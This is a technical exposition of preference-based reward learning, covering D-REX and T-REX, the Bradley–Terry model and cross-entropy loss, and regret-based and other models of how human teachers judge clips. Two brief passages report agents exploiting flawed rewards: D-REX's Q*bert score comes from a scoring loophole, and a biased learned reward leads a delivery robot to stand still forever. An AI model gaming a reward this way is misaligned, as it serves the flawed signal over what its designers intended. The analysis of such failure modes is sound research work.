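| Q\*bert | 770 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 930 | 1,122.5 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks, though reporting its best run somewhat overstates its performance. On Hopper, GAIL did better, and D-REX's standard deviation was 1,574, so some trials must have gone badly. D-REX's very high Q\*bert score comes from a known loophole that yields almost unlimited points, so it is weak evidence that the agent learned to play the game well. Brown and colleagues also checked whether D-REX had merely learned to reward survival, since noisy play tends to end sooner. An agent that received 1 point for every step did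 worse than D-REX on every game except Pong.

Ranking trajectories by how much noise was added to the copied policy removes the need for a person to rank them, but it cannot correct the demonstrator's mistakes. If the demonstrator makes the same mistake every time, the copied policy makes it too. Adding noise makes the mistake rarer in the low-ranked trajectories, so the learned reward will tend to favour the mistake. A person ranking the same trajectories could place those with the mistake lower.

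Burke and colleagues derive rankings from a single demonstration by using the order in which things happen. A sonographer looking for a tumour moves the probe around until the picture is good. Maximum entropy IRL treats the places searched along the way as valuable, whereas Burke and colleagues assume only that a later image is more likely to be better than an earlier one, allowing for setbacks. In a simulated grid world with demonstrators who first had to explore, policies trained on the resulting reward earned 7.4 on average, against 3.3 for maximum entropy IRL. With demonstrators who went straight to the goal, both methods earned about 9.5. They then used the method to train a robotic scanner to find a tumour-like mass in an artificial test body.

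### Whether this is inverse reinforcement learning

The T-REX paper has "inverse reinforcement learning" in its title. Christiano and colleagues write more tentatively that their 2017 method could be seen as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and co-workers proposed in 2016. In that framework, a human and a robot play a game together to maximise the human's reward function. In the 2017 version, the human's only moves would be statements of preference.

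Learning from pairwise preferences can be described as a cooperative game between a human and a robot, but the algorithm in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) makes little use of that description. In such a game, the human might choose answers to teach the robot, for instance by exaggerating a mild dislike so that the robot learns faster. The 2017 system treats every answer as a noisy report of which clip is better, so it would interpret the exaggeration as the human's actual preference.

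Other writers treat the two fields as separate. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes methods such as T-REX as an alternative to classical IRL because they learn from pairwise comparisons instead of plain trajectories. This separation is hard to defend under Russell's broad definition of IRL, because choosing a clip is also behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir's formula covers this choice between two options if summed rewards replace action values.

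Using summed reward in place of action values, however, greatly simplifies computation. An action value depends on what the best policy would do next, so classical IRL has to solve, or partly solve, a planning problem for each candidate reward. Computing the summed reward of a recorded segment takes only addition. Fitting a reward to comparisons therefore becomes ordinary supervised learning. It requires no model of the environment and no assumption about how far ahead the teacher plans, but it does require an assumption about how people judge segments.

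Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use comparisons to learn what values such as efficiency and sustainability mean in a given setting, because an expert's best behaviour would not show how inferior options rank. To learn how heavily a particular agent weighs those values, they apply maximum entropy IRL to everyday behaviour, which they consider easier to collect than judgements.

Combining rewards for different values into a weighted sum requires more than answers of "left" or "right". In an example from Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, a short drive through the city scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who weighs efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability prefers the highway, by −5.4 to −5.6. Doubling the efficiency scores changes no comparison about efficiency alone, but the same driver now prefers the city route, by −9.2 to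 −9.6. The teacher therefore has to say how much better one trajectory is, as a number between 0 and 1. Where such precise answers are unavailable, the paper suggests having people rate each trajectory on a scale, although comparisons had avoided the need for such scores.

Two simulations tested the method, using comparisons computed from known rewards. In a firefighting task with two values, it recovered the agents' weights to within about 0.002. It was less accurate on a map of 714 road segments in Shanghai, because fast roads also save fuel. One simulated driver weighted sustainability, comfort and efficiency at 0, 0.33 and 0.67, and the method inferred 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. The inferred weights still predicted that driver's preference between random pairs of routes 95 per cent of the time.

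## From summed rewards to the probability of a preference

Fitting a reward to a set of "left" and "right" answers requires a formula for how likely each answer is under any given reward. T-REX and the 2017 system of Christiano and colleagues use the same formula. It relies on the summed-reward assumption, which is that a teacher judges a segment only by the sum of the rewards within it. It also assumes that teachers make mistakes, more often when the two segments' sums are close.

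### From odds to a formula

Suppose a teacher, asked many times, picks clip A over clip B at odds of 3 to 1, and clip B over clip C at odds of 2 to 1. A simple guess is that the odds multiply, so that the teacher picks A over C at 6 to 1. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace this rule to Good (1955), who showed that it fixes the form of the model. In logarithms the rule is

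$$\ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} + \ln\frac{P(B \succ C)}{P(C \succ B)} = \ln\frac{P(A \succ C)}{P(C \succ A)},$$

where $A \succ B$ means that the teacher prefers A to B. Now pick any clip as a reference, and let every clip's score be the logarithm of its odds against the reference. By the rule, the log-odds of A against B are A's score minus B's.

The summed-reward assumption supplies the scores. If $\hat r$ is the reward model, segment $i$ has the score $S_i = \sum_t \hat r(o^i_t, a^i_t)$, the sum over its observations and actions. Setting the log-odds equal to $S_1 - S_2$ and solving for the probability gives

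$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_1 - S_2)}}.$$

Suppose the reward model currently gives the robot vacuum 0.5 for a step at the dock and 0 for a step in the hall. The rewards in a clip with two steps at the dock sum to 1.0, and those in a clip with two steps in the hall sum to 0. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers the dock clip is $e/(e+1)$, or 0.731. It would be 0.5 if the sums were equal, 0.881 if the dock clip's sum were higher by 2, and 0.993 if it were higher by 5.

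The sum has no discount factor, so a clip that goes from hall to dock scores the same as one that goes from dock to hall. Christiano and colleagues interpret this as modeling a teacher who does not care when things happen within a clip, and say that a fixed or inferred discount would also have been reasonable.

A real teacher could violate the odds rule, which implies that for any three clips, the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" is exactly as likely as its reverse. A teacher who attends to speed in one pair and smoothness in the next might favour one direction, and no assignment of scores can reproduce that.

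### Thurstone, chess players and Luce's axiom

The idea that hidden scores explain inconsistent comparisons is much older than reinforcement learning. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that a person comparing two things perceives the strength of each with a normally distributed random error and picks whichever seems stronger at that moment. A year later Zermelo derived the formula above, without the summed rewards, to rank chess players. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and it is now named after them. They wrote it as $\pi_1/(\pi_1 + \pi_2)$, where each item's positive strength $\pi$ is the exponential of its score.

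The two approaches differ only in the error distribution they assume. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that describes the largest of many random quantities, Thurstone's account gives the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Thompson and Singh offered a psychological interpretation in 1967. If a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, its error is roughly normal, and if it is the strongest of them, the error follows a Gumbel distribution or one of two relatives. The choice rarely matters in practice because the two fitted models are usually very similar, as Hamilton and colleagues report.

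Luce derived the formula in 1959 from the axiom that removing some options from a set of any size doesn't change the relative chances of choosing the others. The axiom holds exactly when people choose each option with probability proportional to a fixed strength. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Shepard had used a similar ratio in 1957 to model how people confuse one stimulus with another. Christiano and colleagues describe their formula as the Luce–Shepard rule applied to trajectory segments.

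They also compare it with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the probability that one beats the other. Each 400-point difference multiplies the odds by ten, so a gap of 1 in summed reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points. A clip with two steps at the dock is preferred to one with two steps in the hall as often as a player beats an opponent rated 174 points lower.

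Clip ratings are computed differently from chess ratings. A chess player's rating comes from that player's own games, and a player who has won every game has no finite best-fitting rating, because a higher one always fits the record better. Most clips appear in only one comparison, so rating each one separately would be useless. The reward model instead computes a clip's rating from what happens in it, so an answer about one clip also changes the predicted ratings of clips that no teacher has seen.

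### The cost of a wrong prediction

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the teacher's actual answers become as probable as possible. For each pair, Christiano and colleagues record how the answer divides between the segments, as two weights $\mu(1)$ and $\mu(2)$ that add up to 1. A preference for segment 1 gives weights of 1 and 0. The reward model then minimises the cross-entropy loss,

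$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \Big[\mu(1) \ln \hat P(1 \succ 2) + \mu(2) \ln \hat P(2 \succ 1)\Big].$$

When the teacher prefers one clip, the loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to that preference. The loss is $-\ln 0.731 = 0.313$ if the teacher picks the dock clip and $-\ln 0.269 = 1.313$ if the teacher picks the hall clip. For a reward model that scores everything zero, the loss is $-\ln 0.5 = 0.693$ whichever clip the teacher picks.

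If the teacher saw this pair a hundred times and picked the dock 73 times, the loss would be lowest with a gap of about 1. With 95 picks the best gap would be about 2.9. So although a single answer gives only a direction, inconsistent answers carry information about how far apart two clips are. (They do so only under the model's account of why teachers are inconsistent.)

### How credit reaches the right step

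A preference between two clips does not show which part of the chosen clip earned it. Let $P$ be the probability that the reward model gave to the teacher's choice. The derivative of the loss is $-(1-P)$ with respect to the chosen clip's summed reward and $+(1-P)$ with respect to the rejected clip's. Every step's reward has the same weight in its clip's sum, so the gradient pushes the reward of each step up by $1-P$ in the chosen clip and down by $1-P$ in the rejected clip. This push is 0.269 in the dock example, and it approaches zero as $P$ approaches 1.

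Training separates good steps from bad ones because similar steps appear in many clips. For example, if a vacuum's reward model starts at zero everywhere, every $P$ is 0.5 and every push is 0.5 per step. The table shows the sum of the pushes from three answers.

| Teacher's answer | Dock | Hall | Stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| hall, dock over stairs, stairs | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| dock, dock over hall, hall | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
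| hall, hall over hall, stairs | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | +1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

After the first answer alone, the hall has received as much credit as the dock, merely for appearing in the same clip. The other answers take that credit away again. In general, the total push on a kind of step $s$ is

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} (1 - P)\,\big[n_{\text{chosen}}(s) - n_{\text{rejected}}(s)\big],$$

where $n$ counts how often $s$ occurs in each clip. A spaceship drifting across an Atari screen drifts in chosen and rejected clips alike, and the pushes on drifting mostly cancel. Shooting an enemy occurs mainly in chosen clips and collects a positive total. As the fit improves, $1-P$ shrinks for pairs that the model already predicts well, and the pairs it gets wrong come to dominate.

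This works even if no two frames of a game are identical. The reward model is a neural network, so an adjustment that raises its output for one frame also raises it for similar frames. The equal push applies to the network's outputs, but how far each output moves depends on the network.

Overlap cannot separate things that always occur together. If the vacuum's light comes on at the dock and nowhere else, any division of the credit between the light and the location fits the answers equally well. Longer clips also divide the credit from each answer among more steps. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) describes clip length as a trade-off, because longer clips can carry more information per answer but may make the answers noisier.

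### Ties and unanswerable pairs

The standard Bradley–Terry model assigns no probability to a tie, since the probabilities of the two possible preferences already add up to 1. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists extensions that allow ties, including those of Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970). Christiano and colleagues kept the standard model and handled ties in the labels, giving each clip a weight of one half when a teacher judged the two equally good.

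With the dock and hall clips above, the loss for a tie is half of 0.313 plus half of 1.313, or 0.813. The loss is lowest, at 0.693, when the two sums are equal. The gradient therefore moves the sums closer together, here with a magnitude of 0.231 per step. A tie has exactly half the effect of two opposite answers to the same pair, so the model cannot distinguish a teacher who finds two clips equally good from one who has strong but conflicting reactions to them.

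The synthetic teacher was a program that compared Atari clips by their true scores. Ties were common because many clips contained no scoring. Christiano and colleagues report that ties still gave the reward model significant information as long as there were not too many. Using clips instead of single frames kept ties from becoming a large majority.

A teacher can also answer "can't tell", in which case Christiano and colleagues left the pair out of the data. In their instructions for a task in which a pendulum should point upwards, two fallen pendulums are a tie, while a pendulum that has left the screen may call for "can't tell". Recording the second case as a tie would push the two summed rewards closer together without evidence that they should be close. Leaving it out avoids that error but leaves the reward model without direct evidence about the behaviour that teachers find hardest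 to follow.

### A teacher who sometimes answers at random

In the formula so far, mistakes come only from close calls. At a gap of 10, it gives the worse clip a probability of about 0.00005, or one answer in 22,000. People press the wrong key or look away far more often than that. Christiano and colleagues reasoned that human error has a constant part that does not fade as the gap grows, and so they assumed that the teacher answers at random 10 per cent of the time. Half of the random answers are right by luck, which gives

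$$\hat P'(1 \succ 2) = 0.9\,\hat P(1 \succ 2) + 0.05.$$

For the dock and hall clips, the probability falls from 0.731 to 0.708. The change has little effect on close pairs but a large effect on answers that strongly contradict the model's prediction, because every answer now has a probability of at least 0.05 and therefore a loss of at most $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3.0.

| Answer | Loss without error term | Loss with it | Push without | Push with |
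|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with model, gap of 1 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Contradicts model, gap of 1 | 1.31 | 1.23 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Contradicts model, gap of 3 | 3.05 | 2.38 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Contradicts model, gap of 10 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0008 |

Without the error term, the gradient of the loss with respect to the reward gap grows as an answer becomes less plausible under the model. With the term, the gradient peaks at about 0.63, when an answer contradicts a predicted gap of about 1.5, and falls almost to zero at larger gaps. Thurstone's normal curve would have given implausible answers even more influence than Bradley–Terry does. When scaled to match the Bradley–Terry curve as closely as possible, it gives a loss of about 20 for an answer that contradicts a gap of 10.

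Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, show how a contrary answer affects training with the plain cross-entropy loss. Their toy example has five items with feature values 0 to 4 and a reward of $w$ times the feature. Four answers prefer the item with the higher value, and a fifth, deliberately wrong, prefers item 2 to item 4. The wrong answer kept a gradient of about 1.5 throughout training, against 0.3 to 0.4 in the other direction for each right answer, and $w$ barely grew. The loss on these five answers is lowest at a $w$ of about 0.53. Any positive $w$ ranks the items correctly, so the wrong answer reduced the size of the reward without changing the order. A small $w$ is right if the teacher gave such an answer because the items really are close, but it is too small if the answer was a mistake.

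Muslimani and colleagues propose Soft-TAC, a loss equal to 1 minus the hyperbolic tangent of the preferred trajectory's summed reward minus the other's. The loss for a single answer never exceeds 2, and, as with the loss with the error term, answers that contradict the model by a wide margin have little effect on training. In the racing simulator *Gran Turismo 7*, they used 1,429 comparisons of lap times to learn how much weight to put on progress along the track. Soft-TAC gave a weight of 7.0, and agents trained on that reward had an average best lap of 270.7 seconds, compared with a weight of 0.5 and an average of 277.7 seconds for the cross-entropy loss. The size of the weight mattered here because the other parts of the reward stayed fixed. On a simulated lunar lander, the success rates were 70 per cent with Soft-TAC and 50 per cent with cross-entropy, which was not a significant difference.

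The cross-entropy baseline in the Soft-TAC experiments is the plain Bradley–Terry model, without the random answers. The results therefore give good reason to cap the loss from any one answer, which the 2017 system already did, but are only weak evidence that Soft-TAC would beat that system's loss. The proof that label noise leaves the best reward unchanged also applies only as the loss approaches a step function, but the experiments used a smooth loss. Any cap also makes confident errors harder to correct. If the reward model is confidently wrong and the teacher is right, a push of 0.0008 will not correct it, so the correction has to come from pairs on which the model is less confident.

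### Comparisons and demonstrations as the same kind of choice

In the maximum entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues, a path's probability is $e^{S}/Z$, where $S$ is its summed reward and $Z$ is the total of $e^{S}$ over all paths. If there are three paths with sums of 1, 0 and 0, the demonstrator takes the best one with probability $e/(e+2)$, or 0.576, and each of the others with probability 0.212. Among the occasions when the demonstrator takes one of the first two paths, the best path accounts for $0.576/(0.576 + 0.212)$, which is 0.731 again, because $Z$ cancels and leaves the Bradley–Terry formula.

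Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, build a general account on this relationship. They treat any piece of human behaviour as a choice $c$ from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$, made with probability

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta\, r(c')}},$$

where $r(c)$ is the reward of the trajectory that the option stands for and $\beta$ expresses how reliably the person picks the best. In a comparison, $\mathcal{C}$ contains the two clips. In a demonstration, it contains every trajectory the person could have shown. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the formula turns into the hard constraint that the chosen option has at least as much reward as every other, and a comparison becomes the plane that cuts the space of weights in two. (The 2017 formula has no $\beta$, because multiplying all rewards by a constant has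 the same effect.)

The account also covers behaviour that nobody intended as an answer to a preference query. Someone who switches off a robot vacuum as it rolls towards the stairs has chosen between pressing the button and doing nothing. Pressing the button stands for a trajectory in which the vacuum stays where it is, and doing nothing stands for the one it was about to follow. The robot can treat this choice as a preference for the first trajectory over the second.

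Under this account, a demonstration is preferred to many alternatives at once, so it narrows down the reward more than a comparison does, but the designer has to guess what the alternatives were. For instance, the beginner driver who couldn't steer around other cars didn't have collision-free drives among her options. In a comparison, the designer knows both options because they are shown on the screen. The denominator also has only two terms, whereas methods for demonstrations have to approximate a sum over all trajectories. When Jeon and colleagues let a simulated robot choose which kind of evidence to request, demonstrations were the better choice while it knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better for refining its estimate later.

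Both models can also be derived from maximum entropy. Henery in 1986 and Joe in 1988 derived the Bradley–Terry model this way, as the least committed set of probabilities under which every player's expected number of wins equals the actual number. When a reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting it to comparisons produces a similar match between the total features of the chosen clips and the total the model predicts.

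None of this shows that people follow the formula, and Luce doubted that maximum entropy applied to human choice. He also expected his axiom to fail for complicated choices that people make in stages. For example, the driver from A to B decides at each fork, and so takes route 3 twice as often as route 1 or route 2. If route 2 closes, the axiom predicts that the driver will still take route 3 twice as often as route 1, but the driver now splits evenly between them. A choice between two clips has no intermediate stages, so in this respect the assumption is more likely to hold for comparisons than for demonstrations.

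### Language models, and learning without a reward model

For language models, the comparison is usually between two whole answers to the same prompt, and the reward model gives each answer a single score instead of summing over steps. The formula and the loss are otherwise the same. Hejna and Sadigh list summarising, following instructions and answering questions among the applications, but their own method has no separate reward model. For a fixed policy, the action values determine the reward, since $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. For the vacuum that leaves the hall at once, this is $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$, the hall's reward. They substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and fit $Q$ directly to the comparisons. They also penalise large rewards, because adding a constant to every reward changes $Q$ but no preference. On robotics benchmarks with human comparisons,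 the method performed about as well as much larger reward models. If a whole answer counts as one action, Hejna and Sadigh's method reduces to the one Rafailov and co-workers published for language models in 2023. There, the language model's own probabilities define the reward, and the comparisons train the language model directly. Hamilton and colleagues single out that paper for spreading the use of the Bradley–Terry model in language-model development. Muslimani and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most methods for reinforcement learning from preferences still closely follow the 2017 recipe of an explicit reward model and a cross-entropy loss.

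## Whether people judge clips by their summed reward

The preference formula of the 2017 system makes five claims about a teacher at once:

1. Only what happens inside the clip counts.
2. Each step has a worth of its own, and these worths add up.
3. It makes no difference when in the clip a step occurs.
4. The chance of an unexpected answer depends only on the gap between the two sums, along a logistic curve with a small constant rate of random answers.
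5. All the teachers who label a task have the same reward in mind.

The first claim is hard to defend in the case of a delivery robot. Suppose the robot gets a reward of −1 for each step, reaching the goal ends the task with a reward of 50, and falling off a cliff ends it with −50. Two clips start three steps from the goal and last two steps. In one, the robot walks to the square next to the goal. In the other, it wanders to the edge of the cliff, five steps from the goal. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the formula predicts that teachers will choose each one half the time, though almost anyone would pick the first.

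The worse clip can also have the higher sum. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In another, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because it ends before the crash is penalised, while the second includes the penalty for the scrape.

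The claim about timing often fails for the same reason, since people use the end of a clip to guess what comes next. A vacuum driving from the hall to the dock appears to be making progress, while one driving from the dock to the hall does not, but the formula gives both clips the same score.

The logistic curve fits people's answers poorly when two clips are nearly identical. Suppose two drives match frame for frame except that one picks up an extra coin worth 1. The formula predicts that about 27 per cent of answers will favour the drive without the coin, but an attentive teacher would hardly ever choose it. The same gap of 1 between a fast, jerky drive and a slow, smooth one might well produce that many contrary answers, so no single reward scale would fit both pairs.

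### What the 2017 instructions asked for

Christiano and colleagues built the first claim into their instructions. They told contractors to pick the clip in which better things happen and to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." For Atari games, they also told contractors not to worry about how the agent got into its situation, for instance whether it had more lives or had reached a later level. Contractors were to treat an agent that was already dead when the clip began as average play. The instructions therefore excluded both what came before the clip and what would come after it.

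This divides the work sensibly between teacher and agent. If teachers mark down falls when they see them, the reward model learns to give falls low reward, and the agent can then learn through reinforcement learning that standing at the edge of a cliff is risky, so teachers don't have to predict anything. The drawback is that the agent gets no warning about the edge until a fall appears in some clip.

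Other instructions shaped the reward of a single step. In a task where a robot arm should reach a red dot, contractors were told that being near for a while and far for a while is worse than staying at an intermediate distance. A summed reward can produce this preference if each step's reward is minus the squared distance: two steps at distances 0 and 2 sum to −4, while two steps at distance 1 sum to −2. If the reward is minus the distance, the two sums are equal.

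The rule for the one-legged Hopper is harder to reconcile with any sum. Contractors were told to look first at how far the robot moved to the right and, if the two clips were roughly tied, at how high its centre was. Suppose a contractor treats differences of up to 5 centimetres as a rough tie. The robot moves 30 centimetres in clip A, 25 in clip B and 20 in clip C, and its centre is lowest in A and highest in C. The contractor prefers B to A and C to B, because each pair is roughly tied on distance and the second clip shows a higher robot, but prefers A to C, because their distances differ by 10 centimetres. The contractor has followed the instructions, yet no assignment of scores to the three clips reproduces this cycle.

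The contractors were asked to ignore the future when judging clips, but they may not have done so. In the driving game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues report that people tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars, although the game gives no reward until the agent passes one. The labels helped the agent because they differed from the game's own reward, but the experiments did not measure how closely people's answers followed any sum of rewards.

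### Judging decisions by what they cost

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones. Let $V^*(s)$ and $Q^*(s,a)$ be the value and the action value under an optimal policy. The regret of a segment $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big],$$

and the probability of preferring segment 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1))}}.$$

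An optimal action adds nothing to the regret, and every other action adds what it costs. When actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting, the values in the middle of the segment cancel, which leaves

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big).$$

Regret includes the summed reward as well as the values of the first and last states. For the delivery robot, the optimal return is 48 from three steps away, 50 from the square beside the goal and 46 from the cliff edge. The first clip has a regret of $48 - (-2 + 50) = 0$ and the second a regret of $48 - (-2 + 46) = 4$, so the model predicts that teachers choose the first clip 98 per cent of the time.

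The two models agree when outcomes are certain and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task. They therefore differ mainly on short clips cut from the middle of longer behaviour, which the 2017 system used.

The regret model seems less natural when outcomes depend on chance. In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so taking it has no regret even if the agent loses, and playing safe has a regret of 0.5. The model therefore predicts that, 62 per cent of the time, teachers will prefer a clip of the agent losing 10 to a clip of it playing safe. Someone asked to pick the clip in which better things happen would surely pick the safe one. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or its outcome, depending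 on how they are trained and asked. They suggest using the second regret formula for teachers who judge outcomes, even where chance plays a part, because that formula counts good and bad luck.

### A test with a known reward

To compare the models, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. The reward was 50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, −1 for each step on ordinary road and −2 for each step on brick. Coins and roadblocks changed it slightly. The participants saw these rewards as dollar amounts, played practice rounds, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments each. After removing people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

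Since the reward was known, the researchers could hold the difference in summed reward fixed and test whether anything else affected the answers. Among pairs with a difference of −1, and again among pairs with a difference of −2, people favoured segments that improved the agent's position, with rank correlations of at least 0.3. The researchers then measured how well each model predicted answers it had not been fitted to, fitting only a scale factor for the rewards in each.

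| Model of the teacher | Cross-entropy loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The last column converts each loss into a probability. Regret fits better, but neither model comes close to predicting individual answers. Some of the error is unavoidable, because people could also answer that two segments were the same, and a model that gives ties zero probability cannot predict those answers well. The regret model also assumes that people can tell which move is best, but the game was hard enough that participants often could not.

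The rewards learned from these answers differed most when data were scarce. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always led to near-optimal deliveries. With between 18 and 91, the regret model did so more often. If anything, the test favored the summed-reward model, because the researchers collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help it. Without that batch, its policies did worse than moving at random.

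They also ran each model on answers it had generated, in 100 random versions of the game. The regret model reached near-optimal behaviour more often at every dataset size. So even people who followed the summed-reward model perfectly would have to answer more questions than people who followed the regret model perfectly, at least in small grid worlds with a few features.

The delivery study is strong evidence that people who understand a task take prospects into account, but it is weaker evidence about people told not to. Its participants had learned the goal and prices of the whole task before they compared anything, whereas Christiano and colleagues told their 2017 contractors to disregard what they couldn't see. The study therefore doesn't establish that those contractors judged by regret.

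The regret model also brings back the planning problem that summed rewards avoid, because $V^*$ and $Q^*$ change whenever the reward changes. Knox and colleagues avoided this by preparing a set of policies in advance and estimating the optimal values from the best of them under each candidate reward. That worked for a linear reward with six features, although the loss was unstable during training. They consider scaling the method up an open problem.

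### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people judge by regret, the success of systems that assume summed reward needs explaining. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, found a good part of the explanation in the algebra. The optimal advantage of an action is $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is the regret of one step with its sign reversed. Both models of the teacher then have the same form,

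$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\sum_t g(\sigma_{1,t}) - \sum_t g(\sigma_{2,t})\right)}},$$

with $g$ equal to the reward in one and to $A^*$ in the other. The fitting procedure is identical. If the teacher judges by regret, the network that everyone calls a reward model has learned an approximation of the optimal advantage.

An agent trained on the exact advantage as if it were a reward still learns the right behaviour. In every state the best action has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so the highest possible return is 0, and the agent can get it only by taking the best action every time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the vacuum gets 0 for heading to the dock or staying there, and −0.9 for dawdling in the hall or leaving the dock. The penalty for dawdling is immediate, so the agent doesn't have to discover that the hall leads to something better. In a test on 100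 small grid worlds, a standard learning algorithm learned faster from the learned advantage than from the true reward.

The discount factor also stops mattering, since everything after the current step is worth 0 under optimal play. Strictly speaking, reinforcement learning isn't needed either, because an agent could just take the action with the highest advantage.

Errors in what the network learns cause the trouble. Adding a constant to every step's reward leaves all comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged, so people's answers do not determine the constant. In the delivery game, an optimal step should score 0 and standing still −1. If the network's outputs are all 1.5 too high, standing still earns 0.5 per step for ever, and the robot does better by never delivering anything. Knox and colleagues state the general rule using loops, which are stretches of behaviour that end where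 they began. The agent will avoid finishing the task if any loop has a positive total and will try to finish if every loop has a negative total, whether or not it should. In 75 of 1,080 training runs, treating the learned function as a reward performed differently from taking its highest-scoring action, and in 73 of those runs the rule predicted which approach did better.

So the mistake is harmless when the best action in every state has a learned value of 0. Including segments that continue past the end of a task, with the agent staying in a final state, moves these values closer to 0 but not all the way. Shifting them by hand would make them exactly 0, but would spoil the result if the teacher had judged by summed reward, and Knox and colleagues advise against it. They also warn against taking this result as a reason to trust the summed-reward model, because an arbitrary bias for or against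 finishing the task still often arises.

A second problem arises when the environment changes. If someone moves the vacuum's dock, an advantage learned in the old layout keeps rewarding the vacuum for driving to the old spot. Because an advantage depends on the best plans for one environment, it loses the main benefit Russell saw in inferring a reward instead of copying behaviour.

For language models, the code is the same under both readings, but the second arguably makes better sense of existing practice. Developers of chat systems typically trained the model to maximise the score of each reply without considering the rest of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, since rewards are supposed to accumulate over a conversation. If people judge by regret, the score is an advantage, which already includes the effect of a reply on later turns, so picking the best-scoring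 reply is the right thing to do.

### Forecasting the agent on the screen

The regret model asks a lot of teachers, who must know how an optimal agent would behave. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, published in August, place their model between summed reward and regret. Their teacher adds up the rewards in the clip and then estimates how the agent in the clip would fare if it carried on in its present manner. A segment of $L$ steps has the score

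$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \gamma^{k-1} r(s_k,a_k) + \gamma^{L-1}\,\hat Q(s_L,a_L),$$

where $\hat Q$ is the expected return of the current policy from the last step onwards, with an error of at most $\nu$. The difference between two scores goes into the usual logistic formula.

The two models value the square at the cliff edge differently. The regret model values it at 46, because an optimal robot would turn round. The other model uses the prospects of the robot on the screen. Suppose that robot is clumsy, and from the edge it falls half the time and otherwise reaches the goal by the shortest route. The square is then worth $0.5 \times (-50) + 0.5 \times 46 = -2$. If the robot would have no trouble from the square beside the goal, the gap between the two clips is about 52 under this model, against 4 under the regret model. A teacher who reacts badly to the cliff-edge clip because this robot might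 fall is behaving more like the teacher in SP3O.

Unlike regret, this score does not subtract the value of the starting state. For example, suppose one competent robot starts two steps from the goal and wastes two moves, while another starts ten steps away and moves two steps closer. Both clips sum to −2, and the final positions are worth 49 and 43. Ignoring discounting, the SP3O model scores the first clip higher by 6, and the regret model scores the second higher by 2. Nobody has settled which model is closer to how people answer. Knox and colleagues combined the start and end values into one difference in their analysis, and Assmus and colleagues used only simulated teachers.

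Their purpose was a training method that dispenses with a reward model. SP3O estimates the score difference directly from the share of answers favouring each segment and uses it to adjust the policy. Their analysis bounds the error in estimating a policy's value from $N$ observed steps, with probability $1-\delta$, by

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L \log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu .$$

Short clips depend heavily on the teacher's forecast (the second term). Long clips discount the forecast but leave fewer segments to average over (the first term). On a simulated running robot, the best clip length grew with the number of steps the teacher could view. On three simulated robots, at least one of the tested clip lengths outperformed the rival methods at the longest time horizon.

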